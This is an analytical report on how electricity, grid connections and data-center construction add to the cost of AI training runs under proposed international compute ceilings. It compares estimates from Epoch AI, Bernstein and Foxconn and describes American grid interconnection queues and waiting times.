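# Electricity, grid connections and data-center construction in the cost of AI training under a compute ceiling

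## What a training run under a compute ceiling has to pay for

A compute ceiling is a fixed limit on the amount of computation a developer may use to train a single AI model. Several groups of researchers have proposed that governments agree internationally to adopt one. They expect the most dangerous future systems to need enormous amounts of computation, and they regard computation as easier to police than software because it takes scarce, specialized chips that only a few companies make. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes such a ceiling in *How to not build AGI*, but he warns that it will be harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. More states and firms can then afford to reach or break the limit.

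But chips need electricity, a grid connection, power equipment, cooling, land and a building, and the prices of these do not fall with the price of chips. They make up the power and facility costs of a training run, which are separate from spending on chips, servers and networking. These costs matter most to a late entrant, a state or firm that wants to train a model at the ceiling but has not yet done so.

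### Training runs, FLOP and chips

Modern AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a set of numbers, often billions or trillions, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains training as repeatedly adjusting those numbers so that the network scores better at some task. A training run is this process from start to finish, and for a large model it takes weeks or months.

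Every adjustment takes arithmetic. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number of FLOP in a run measures its size. FLOP per second measures speed, as miles per hour does. People write the large totals as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. According to IFP, an American think tank, an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to train GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023.

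Developers therefore use accelerator chips, which perform many multiplications at once. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one of these chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. It is a short account of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI.

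No training run gets the peak speed out of its chips, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Compute utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. At 50% utilization, an H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 10^24 FLOP would take a single chip about 63 years and a thousand chips 23 days.

Chips improve in price-performance, which is computing speed per dollar of hardware, and in energy efficiency, which is the number of FLOP performed per joule or kilowatt-hour of electricity. The growth of price-performance determines how fast the chip part of the bill shrinks. The two ratios need not rise together, since a chip that costs half as much for the same speed can still draw the same power.

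### The proposed ceilings

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found four that specify a ceiling in FLOP. The lowest is in the full version of the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a "Compute Pause Button", sets a ceiling ten times higher. Aguirre's limit is a hundred times higher than that, as is the one in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

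| Proposal | Ceiling on training, in FLOP | Lighter rules start at |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 (licensing) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (reporting and licensing) |

The top and bottom of this table differ by a factor of a thousand in FLOP, so on the same chips they differ by about the same factor in electricity use.

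The lower ceilings would forbid training runs of a size that developers have already completed many times. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, both above their limit. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities would appear. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. When Aguirre suggested the 10^27 ceiling in early 2025, it was higher than the training compute of any existing model.

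These numbers are less firm than they look in a table. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling and write that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same figure as a strict prohibition. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the group probably intended the stricter reading. Aguirre counts all the computation that goes into a model's output, which is somewhat broader than a single training run, and describes 10^27 as a starting point that regulators could adjust. Scher and colleagues also leave their thresholds open to negotiation. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, so any sensible ceiling would have to fall over time.

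Earlier proposals varied even more widely, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025). Miotti co-wrote the proposal for 10^21 FLOP, one-millionth of the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*.

None of these ceilings is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places such international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage", and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The European Union and the United States have used FLOP thresholds for milder purposes than setting a maximum. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and an American executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

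### From the grid to the chip, and the heat back out

Electricity reaches a large data center over high-voltage lines, typically at 100,000 volts or more. At a substation on or beside the site, transformers lower the voltage to tens of thousands of volts or less, and heavy switches and breakers let the operator isolate a fault. Cables carry the power to smaller transformers next to each building, which lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. Batteries can cover an interruption of a few minutes, and diesel generators outside take over if the outage lasts longer. Power supplies in the server racks convert alternating current to direct current, and converters beside each chip lower the voltage to about one volt.

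Some developers put power plants at the data center, to use instead of a grid connection or until one arrives. This on-site generation shortens the distance electricity travels to reach the data center but changes little after that, because the voltage still has to be lowered and the servers still need protection from interruptions.

Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat. Fans or liquid running through metal plates remove it from the chips, and at large sites a loop of water then carries it outdoors. There it escapes through cooling towers, which evaporate water, or through chillers, which work like large refrigerators.

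The type of cooling equipment depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small a secret data center must be for satellites to miss it. They estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large water-cooled chiller plant or an array of cooling towers. One with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container and uses the same kind of cooling units as an ordinary commercial building. A developer can therefore buy standard equipment for a small project, and perhaps use an existing building, but has to commission an industrial plant for a large one.

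### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy. A thousand watts make a kilowatt, a thousand kilowatts a megawatt and a thousand megawatts a gigawatt. A megawatt-hour is the energy a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. A site that draws a steady 10 megawatts uses 240 megawatt-hours a day and 7,200 in a 30-day month.

A developer gets energy and capacity in different ways. Energy, measured in megawatt-hours, is bought from a utility or a power producer, and a developer who uses less of it pays less. Capacity, measured in megawatts, requires a grid connection, with large enough lines, transformers and a substation in place before the first chip switches on. The grid also needs enough generation to serve the data center when demand peaks.

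A compute ceiling constrains the energy a training run uses much more tightly than the power capacity it needs. The energy depends on the number of FLOP, the energy efficiency of the chips and the overhead of the site, while the capacity also depends on how fast the developer wants to finish. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days and five thousand running for 60 days do the same amount of arithmetic and use about the same energy, but the smaller cluster needs half the megawatts. A developer with a weak grid connection can therefore accept a slower run, though this ties up its servers for longer and rivals may have advanced by the time it ends.

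A site's load factor is its average power draw divided by its design capacity. A site designed for 10 megawatts that averages 8 has a load factor of 80%. A high load factor spreads the cost of the connection over more hours of use. Data centers have high load factors. Koopmanschap and Barten describe their demand as high, continuous and flat, whereas most commercial buildings use far less electricity at night.

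### How much of the power reaches the chips

IT power is the power that servers and networking equipment draw. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power the whole site draws divided by its IT power. A site that draws 13 megawatts to supply 10 megawatts of IT power has a PUE of 1.3, and the other 3 megawatts go to cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment.

Accelerator chips draw only part of the IT power. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, estimated in December 2025 that the chips account for about 40% of the power in a leading AI data center. For every kilowatt the accelerators draw, a complete server draws 1.53 kilowatts, because it also holds ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips. Network switches and management computers raise that by a factor of 1.14, to 1.74 kilowatts of IT power. With a PUE of 1.4, the whole site draws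 2.44 kilowatts. The chips therefore take 41% of the total, the rest of the IT equipment about 30%, and cooling, lighting and losses about 29%.

These figures describe the site at full load and come mostly from Nvidia's specifications for one family of machines, the GB200, so a real site may differ. The PUE of 1.4 is an average of two outside estimates, 1.44 for all data centers above 30 megawatts and 1.35 for AI data centers with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI used a rounder multiplier of 2.5 to estimate that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need 30 gigawatts. That is close to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

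Other writers attribute a larger share of the energy to the chips. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, reports that chips can use 50% to 60% of the energy in the very large data centers of the big cloud companies. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* puts the share for whole servers at around 75% in large sites optimized for AI, compared with the 63% that Epoch AI's factors imply.

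Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between peak and average PUE. Cooling uses the most power on the hottest days, so PUE is higher at peak than over a year, and an efficient large site may average about 1.15. Replacing 1.4 with 1.15 in Epoch AI's calculation gives the chips 50% of the site's power and the servers 76%, close to what Ritchie and Brookings report. Chips that draw 10 megawatts need a grid connection of about 24 megawatts, because the connection has to cover the site's peak demand, but the electricity bill for the same chips at full load reflects an average closer to 20 megawatts.

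### Adding up things that last for different lengths of time

Electricity is a running cost that the developer pays during the training run, while a building is a purchase that lasts long after the run ends. To add the two, accountants use an annualized cost, which is the yearly running costs plus the cost of purchases spread, with interest, over the life of the equipment.

At 8% interest, a $10 million building that lasts 20 years costs about $1.0 million a year, while $10 million of servers that last five years cost about $2.5 million a year. Comparing construction budgets therefore tends to overstate the share of buildings and grid connections in the cost of a run.

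A run that occupies the site for three months would cost a quarter of the annual amount, or $875,000 in this example, plus its electricity. This assumes somebody pays to use the site for the other nine months. If a state builds a data center for one run and has no further use for it, the cost of that run must include the whole purchase price, less whatever the state recovers through resale.

Renting avoids the problem, because a commercial rent has to cover the chips, the electricity and a share of the building. Scher and colleagues used the October 2025 rental price of Nvidia's B200 chips at CoreWeave, a cloud company, to estimate what existing models would cost to train. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the cost of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, in Texas, as $32 billion, and its computing power as more than 250 times that of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4.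 Since GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a run at either of the two lower ceilings would need only a small part of such a site.

### Price and access

The question is how many dollars power and facilities add to each training run. Part of the answer depends on the cost floor, which is what a run of fixed size would still cost if its computing hardware were free. If this floor is low, cheaper chips will keep making runs at the ceiling affordable to new developers, but if it is high, they will stop doing so at some point.

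Whether a late entrant can get enough power at a particular place by a particular date is a separate question from what the power costs. The industry calls the wait between choosing a site and receiving the electricity it needs "time to power". Electricity could be a minor item in a run's budget and still determine when the run can begin, because a developer with the money for a substation may have to wait years for one. Conversely, a state with idle power plants might find that nobody will sell it chips.

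## The view that chips, not power, make training expensive

Some researchers think that computing hardware is a late entrant's main expense, and that anyone who can buy the chips can also pay for the power and buildings to run them. They rely on cost breakdowns, several of them from Epoch AI. In all of these, a developer spends several times as much on servers and networking as on electricity. Estimates of the cost of buildings, cooling and power equipment vary, and the combined share for power and facilities ranges from a fifth to two-fifths of the total.

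### What training cost up to 2023

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed historical figures. It estimates the cost of training 41 models released up to 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

Hardware keeps most of its value after a run of a few months, so they charged each run only for the value that its chips and servers lost in that time. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as the price-performance of new chips improves, which works out at about 28% a year. Their formula is:

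hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The factor is 0.32 and not 0.28 because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line, which makes little difference over a few months. They then added electricity:

electricity cost = chip-hours × rated power per chip × share of rated power drawn × PUE × price per kilowatt-hour

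The rated power includes each chip's share of its server. For Nvidia chips, Cottier and colleagues assumed that servers draw 75% of their rated power on average.

An H100 that costs $31,000 new loses about $1.14 of value per hour under this method. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) report in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* that a server with eight H100s draws an average of 7.3 kilowatts during training, or 0.91 kilowatts per chip. With a PUE of 1.1 and electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one chip for an hour costs about 8 cents. That is 7% of the combined hourly cost of depreciation and electricity.

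The study's averages are similar. AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the server 29%, the links between servers 17% and energy 9%.

These percentages cover only the final training run. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues also counted experiments, failed attempts and the pay of research staff. With these included, energy made up 2% to 6% of the total, hardware 47% to 64%, and staff 29% to 49%. The energy share fell mainly because of staff costs, since experiments need hardware and electricity in roughly the same proportions as the final run. A late entrant that copied a published method with a small team would spend less on staff, so its energy share would be closer to 9%.

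A developer has to raise much more money in advance than the final run costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated the hardware and energy cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million, but put the price of the hardware at $800 million. The gap is this large because the run used up only a small part of the hardware's useful life. A company that keeps its cluster busy afterwards can count the run as costing $40 million, but a late entrant that cannot rent chips needs closer to $800 million before it can start. If GPT-4's costs followed the average split, the run's electricity cost less than $4 million.

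However, Cottier and colleagues counted electricity but left out the building, the cooling plant and the power equipment, so the 9% is not the combined share for power and facilities. They also left out maintenance, data-center staff and interest on the money that developers borrow to buy hardware.

Their totals are probably too low as a result. When they priced the same runs at cloud rental rates, the costs were about twice as high on average. For Meta's OPT-175B, they estimated $700,000, while the hourly rate in Meta's training log implies $1.98 million. Rental rates include the cloud company's profit as well as its buildings and interest, so the gap does not measure the cost of the missing facilities. They warn that their estimate for any single model could be wrong by a factor of three or four.

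"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" is best known for its finding that the cost of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The cost grew because the runs kept getting larger. A compute ceiling would stop that, so the finding is of little use for estimating costs under one.

### A one-gigawatt site, line by line

In May 2026 Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published a model that includes the buildings. It describes a typical American data center with one gigawatt of IT power, owned by a large cloud company and filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which are cabinets of linked servers with 72 AI chips each. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership. The annualized cost is $8.5 billion, or $8.5 million per megawatt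 of IT power.

Epoch AI lists its inputs, so the electricity bill is easy to reproduce. The PUE is 1.14 and the load factor is 71%, so a site with one gigawatt of IT power draws 0.81 gigawatts on average, or 7.1 million megawatt-hours a year. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, this electricity costs $0.59 billion a year, which is 7% of the annualized total.

The price is an average of what industrial customers paid in each US state in 2024, weighted toward states with more data center projects. The load factor is an average of four estimates for data centers in general, and a training run may well draw more. Newkirk and colleagues assume that servers in training average 86% of their maximum power. At that load factor, the bill would be $0.72 billion, or about 8% of the total.

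The other running costs are small. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare data centers on the ground and in orbit. For a one-gigawatt site on the ground, he put labor at $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion a year, maintenance at $0.1 billion, and taxes and land at no more than $0.1 billion.

Construction accounts for most of the power and facility cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers divides the $38 billion into $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. Epoch AI based the facility cost on a construction company's price index for the main US markets and added 7% to 10% for liquid cooling. The utility works are mainly substations, which Epoch AI priced using the cost guide of MISO, a grid operator in the central United States.

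To annualize these purchases, Epoch AI multiplies them by a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for facilities.

| Item | Purchase cost | Yearly cost | Share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 billion | $6.2 billion | 73% |
| Facility, land and utility works | $12 billion | $1.6 billion | 18% |
| Electricity | none | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Labor, maintenance, taxes and other running costs | none | $0.3 billion | 4% |

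The yearly costs in the table add up to $8.7 billion. This is slightly more than Epoch AI's total because the inputs are rounded and Epoch AI treats land separately.

Construction and electricity together cost about $2.15 billion a year, of which electricity is only about a quarter. Power and facilities therefore make up 25% of the total cost, or 29% if all the other running costs are counted as facility costs too. People who cite electricity's 7% share as the cost of powering AI leave out the substations, cooling equipment and buildings needed to use the electricity.

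At these rates, a run that used 10 megawatts of IT power for three months would cost about $21 million. Power and facilities would account for $5.4 million of that, including $1.5 million for electricity. A real site of that size would probably cost more per megawatt. In Epoch AI's earlier model of a 100-megawatt site with H100 servers, the cost was $10.8 million per megawatt a year. Epoch AI changed the servers and several prices as well as the size of the site, so economies of scale explain only part of the drop to $8.5 million.

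The result depends most on how long the servers are assumed to last. Epoch AI gets an annual cost of about $13 billion if IT equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Power and facilities cost $2.15 billion a year in both cases, so their share rises from about 17% to 31%. A ceiling could plausibly lengthen the useful life of servers, because a developer does not need the newest chips to complete a run of fixed size. Hardware would then cost less per year, and power and facilities would make up a larger share of the total.

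The model also reflects American conditions. Epoch AI assumes no sales tax on equipment, because most states exempt data centers, and bases most other inputs on US averages. It also assumes all the power comes from the grid, and notes that on-site generation would probably make the facility more expensive.

### Why other estimates give different shares

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports that the brokerage Bernstein put the cost of building and equipping one gigawatt at about $35 billion, well below Nvidia's own figure of $50 billion to $60 billion. GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, account for 39% of Bernstein's estimate and networking for about 13%. Mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third, including generators and turbines (6%), transformers (5%), backup power supplies (4%) and cooling (4%).

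Bernstein counted $3.4 million of computing hardware and $2.5 million of physical infrastructure per rack. Infrastructure is therefore 42% of the purchase cost, so Bernstein probably also counted the building and some other items as infrastructure.

A more recent estimate covers Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia hardware that follows the GB200. Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, reports figures from Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers. Liu said that a one-gigawatt site would cost up to $47 billion and hold about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. The racks would cost $32 billion, which leaves about $15 billion, or 31%, for everything else. He put the yearly electricity bill at $1.3 billion and hardware depreciation at six times that, or $7.8 billion. Epoch AI's factor of 0.24, applied to $32 billion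 of racks, also gives $7.8 billion.

The last column of the next table applies Epoch AI's two factors to all three estimates.

| Estimate | Purchase cost per gigawatt | Share of purchase cost outside computing hardware | Yearly electricity bill | Power and facility share of annualized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $38 billion | 32% | $0.59 billion | 25% |
| Bernstein | $35 billion | 42% | $1.3 billion | 40% |
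| Foxconn | up to $47 billion | 31% | $1.3 billion | 29% |

Part of the confusion in public discussion comes from comparing purchase costs with annualized costs. Construction makes up 32% of the purchase cost of Epoch AI's site but only 18% of its annualized cost, because buildings outlast servers. Bernstein's analyst, Stacy Rasgon, likewise said of his own figures that servers and networking make up an even larger share of the true economic cost than of the purchase price. Bernstein's "one third" for mechanical and electrical systems is a share of a construction budget that leaves out electricity, while the 9% for energy in Cottier and colleagues' study leaves out construction, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

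The electricity bills differ mostly because the estimates assume different prices. Bernstein assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, at which a gigawatt running at full power all year would cost $1.3 billion. Foxconn's bill is the same, which implies about the same price if the site always runs at full power. This price is 1.8 times Epoch AI's, and constant full power accounts for the rest of the difference. With an electricity bill like Epoch AI's, Foxconn's share would fall from 29% to 24%, and Bernstein's from 40% to 34%.

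The rest of the gap depends on which spending counts as facility spending. Foxconn's racks include most of the computing hardware, but the other $15 billion may include switches and storage as well as buildings. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites Bank of America research that puts IT equipment at about 80% of capital spending, rising to 84% for sites with Rubin chips. If IT equipment makes up 84% of Foxconn's $47 billion, only about $7.5 billion goes to the facility, and the power and facility share is 19%.

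A "gigawatt" can refer to IT power or total site power. Epoch AI quotes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power but typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. The choice changes the purchase cost per gigawatt by a fifth but has little effect on the cost shares.

Epoch AI's 25% is the best single figure for a large American site because its inputs are public and it covers both construction and electricity. Bernstein's 40% is less reliable as a share of yearly cost because it combines a brokerage's breakdown of purchase costs with Epoch AI's factors. Still, it shows that the gap between hardware costs and all other costs is smaller than the energy figures suggest.

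### What more expensive power would add

If a late entrant had to pay three times the American price for electricity, or 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would add about $1.2 billion a year to a total of $8.5 billion on Epoch AI's figures, an increase of 14%. A 19% rise in the price of servers and networking would add the same amount. Industrial electricity in the United Kingdom does cost about three times as much as in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

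In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI overview, Ostrovsky (2026) concludes that operators willing to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power, and argues from this that American power supply will probably keep up with AI. If operators who can pay for chips can also pay for power, expensive electricity alone would keep few late entrants from reaching the compute ceiling. Almost anyone who can afford $8.5 billion can afford $9.7 billion, and the same holds for runs a hundredth or a thousandth the size.

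The case is stronger for commercial developers because they earn rental income. In a model of a 100-megawatt American site, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that electricity costs less than 5% of annual revenue. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy (2026)* estimates that a data center using NVL72 racks costs about $4.5 million per rack to build and $190,000 per rack each year to run, including $105,000 for electricity. At on-demand rental prices, it would pay for itself in about a year. An operator with such margins could outbid most other industries for electricity. A state that trains a model for its own use has no rental income, but its electricity would still be cheap compared with the chips.

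The 14% increase from tripling the electricity price depends on the starting price. At Bernstein's and Foxconn's 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and constant full power, electricity already costs $1.3 billion a year, and tripling the price would add a quarter to a third to the annualized cost. Construction costs also vary between countries. Doubling them would add about 18% to Epoch AI's total, more than that 14%.

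The view is also weaker for a developer that makes its own chips. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's gross profit accounts for about 29% of the spending on an AI data center. That is about $10 billion of a $35 billion site, not far below Epoch AI's entire construction budget. Racks with custom chips, whose designers earn smaller margins, would cut the purchase cost of the site by about 19%. If the whole saving comes from computing hardware, the power and facility share is 50% on Bernstein's figures.

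This is the highest share that any of these figures yield, and it combines expensive electricity with a broad definition of infrastructure. It still matters for a state like China, which has its own chip designers and could supply their chips to its developers at cost. Chips are expensive partly because of Nvidia's pricing power, which can change without technical progress. How the share changes as chips improve depends on their price per watt as well as their price-performance.

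### What a cost share leaves out

For a state that builds a site for a single training run, the purchase price matters more than the annualized cost. The facility accounts for 32% of the purchase price according to Epoch AI's figures, or 42% according to Bernstein's.

Resale could then make the facility a larger cost than the chips. At Epoch AI's prices, a site with 10 megawatts of IT power costs about $380 million, including $260 million for servers and networking. If those lose value at the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed, the state could sell them after three months for only about $20 million less than it paid. It would still own $120 million of buildings, cooling equipment and substations, which it cannot ship to a buyer abroad. If it found no other use for them, the facility would be by far the largest cost of the run.

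This is an extreme case, because an agreement with a compute ceiling might also restrict the trade in used chips, and most governments could find a use for a working data center. But the claim that chips make training expensive holds best for a developer that keeps its data center busy for years.

Cost shares also don't measure the time spent waiting for power. Cottier and colleagues pointed out that power can be hard to obtain even when energy is a small share of the cost, and expected that regulation and logistics might cause bottlenecks. Investing.com's account of the Bernstein estimate describes running costs as modest but utility-scale power as a key bottleneck.

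In a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the cost of electricity reduces the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American data center by $441 million, and opening a year late reduces it by $543 million. Both losses are around 5% of the lifetime value, which is about $10 billion. The comparison depends on high rental prices for chips, since most of what the owner loses by waiting is rent. A government that wants a single AI model for its own purposes would lose little income by waiting, but it would lose time, which these estimates leave out.

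Newkirk and colleagues found that a developer who needs power quickly is often better off not choosing the cheapest electricity. They compared grid connections, on-site gas plants and on-site solar panels with batteries across the United States. Their preferred solar design rarely had the lowest cost per kilowatt-hour. But when they included the value of computing lost while waiting for power, it was the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or in 55% if gas plants became available sooner.

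Epoch AI's model doesn't include such a loss. It covers a site that already has its grid connection, so its cost estimate is $8.5 million per megawatt per year whether the developer waited one year or five for the substation.

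## The view that access to power is the real limit

Many AI developers and energy analysts think a shortage of power holds back AI more than a shortage of chips does. Training can't begin until a data center's chips, building and power are all in place, so whichever arrives last determines the start date, even if it costs little.

In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, servers and networking cost about ten times as much per year as electricity. If the servers arrive a year before the power, the owner loses about as much as ten years of electricity would cost.

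### Who holds the view, and why

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that electricity supply is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. According to CSIS, developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price or access to land. Even advanced chips come second, because the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own. CSIS gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which rented gas generators for its Memphis data center because a full grid connection would have taken too long, even though electricity from such generators costs much more than electricity from a large power plant.

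The heads of several AI companies have also described power as a limit. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) quotes three of them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia predicted that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that the supply of energy would limit the supply of AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power.

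Nadella's remark is the most informative of the four, since a chief executive has little reason to falsely claim that his company has unused chips. The other three are predictions from people who would benefit if governments made power easier to get. Huang has a further interest, because customers short of power have a reason to replace old chips with more efficient ones.

*Build AI in America*, published in July 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates that the United States will need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity for AI by 2028. Anthropic based this partly on outside forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected AI computing equipment to need about 80 gigawatts worldwide in 2028, including 56 in the United States. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, expected AI to need 117 gigawatts worldwide. American data centers use almost half of the world's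 data center power, and half of RAND's figure is about 58 gigawatts.

Anthropic also estimated demand from the size of single training runs. It expected to use a 2-gigawatt data center for one run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt data center for one run in 2028. If four or five American companies did the same in 2028, they would need 20 to 25 gigawatts for their largest runs. Many forecasters expect that running finished models for users will take at least as much power as training, which would bring the total to 40 or 50 gigawatts. CSIS thought power was already the limit, but Anthropic expected shortages to start significantly restricting American AI around 2028.

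People who hold this view also disagree about what is scarce. CSIS thinks it is power plants. The United States has added 172 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2010, but much of it is wind and solar, which may produce little when demand peaks. Grid operators therefore count only part of each plant's rated output. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, counts 84% for coal plants, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. When CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country, it found that dependable capacity had not grown since 2010 and might have shrunk. It concluded that every new gigawatt of data centers now needs a new gigawatt of dependable generation in the same region.

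An article in Works in Progress argues that the country has enough electricity but has difficulty delivering it. Grid companies build for peaks that last a few hours a year, and in 2024 the Texas grid left 42% of its capacity unused half the time. But a data center can make only limited use of this spare capacity unless it agrees to cut its demand during peaks such as heat waves. The article's figures also suggest that generating capacity is becoming scarce. Electricity suppliers in PJM's region paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to reserve capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before, and PJM still could not buy enough to meet its forecast.

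### How a data center gets connected

A developer cannot simply order a hundred megawatts from the local utility. Engineers first have to check whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the extra load. The steps are roughly the same on every large American grid, and similar for power plants and large users:

1. The developer submits a request that gives the location and the number of megawatts.
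2. Engineers carry out a system impact study. They add the new site to a computer model of the grid at peak demand, look for equipment that it would overload, and estimate the cost of the necessary upgrades.
3. The developer looks at the estimate and decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. Engineers work out how to join the site to the grid and give the developer a second quote. A developer who accepts it signs a connection agreement.
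5. The utility builds the upgrades.

The process for connecting a data center varies by region. PJM, whose territory includes Northern Virginia and stretches west to Chicago, has a queue for power plants but not for data centers, whose developers deal with the local utility first. *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) explains that utilities report the large projects they expect to serve, and PJM judges how likely each one is before adding it to its demand forecast.

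The developer also needs land-use and environmental permits from federal, state and local authorities, generally before construction starts. Anthropic estimated that a gigawatt-scale data center could take up to two years to build, so a site meant to open in 2028 would need its permits by 2026.

### Why the queues grow

For years, asking for a connection cost almost nothing, and grid operators took requests in the order they arrived. Developers therefore had good reason to apply early, before they had customers or financing. Some also applied for the same project in several places to find the cheapest connection. Works in Progress reports that developers withdrew 72% of the requests made since 2000, though this figure probably applies more to power plants than to data centers.

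Withdrawals cause further delay. If a study finds that the first project in the queue needs a new transformer, engineers assume the transformer will exist when they study the projects behind it. If the first project then drops out, nobody builds the transformer, and the engineers may have to redo the later studies. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade bill of a 242-megawatt wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. As waits get longer and costs harder to predict, developers submit still more speculative requests.

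In October 2025, developers were seeking to connect data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts to the Texas grid, whose record peak for all customers is 85.9 gigawatts. Most of these data centers will probably never be built, so the total is a poor measure of the power shortage, though advocates of the view often cite such figures. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data from a few months earlier, counted just over 80 gigawatts of data centers that could open in the United States by 2030. PJM expects data centers to add up to about 30 gigawatts of demand in its region between 2025 and 2030, and *Planning*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, stresses the need to avoid counting the same project twice. Projects that will never be built still delay the others, because engineers have to study both.

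Grid operators have responded by asking for larger deposits and proof that the developer controls the land. They also study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal affects fewer study results. PJM started its first round under such rules in September 2026. According to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026), PJM received 811 applications from power plants and storage projects, and 617 remained when the first phase began. These total nearly 169 gigawatts of capacity, and PJM intends to finish studying them in one to two years.

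### How long the waits are

Writers on this subject often use waits for power plants as evidence about data centers. The table keeps them apart.

| What is waiting | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants, from request to connection agreement | median of 34 months for agreements signed in 2023 | Works in Progress |
| Power plants, full wait for a connection | median of 55 months in 2023, under 20 months in 2005 | Works in Progress |
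| Data centers in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | CSIS |
| Transformers and circuit breakers from US factories | about 3 years | Anthropic |
| Gas turbines | deliveries extending past 2028 for orders placed around 2025 | CSIS |
| New transmission lines | average of more than 10 years since 2005 | Anthropic |

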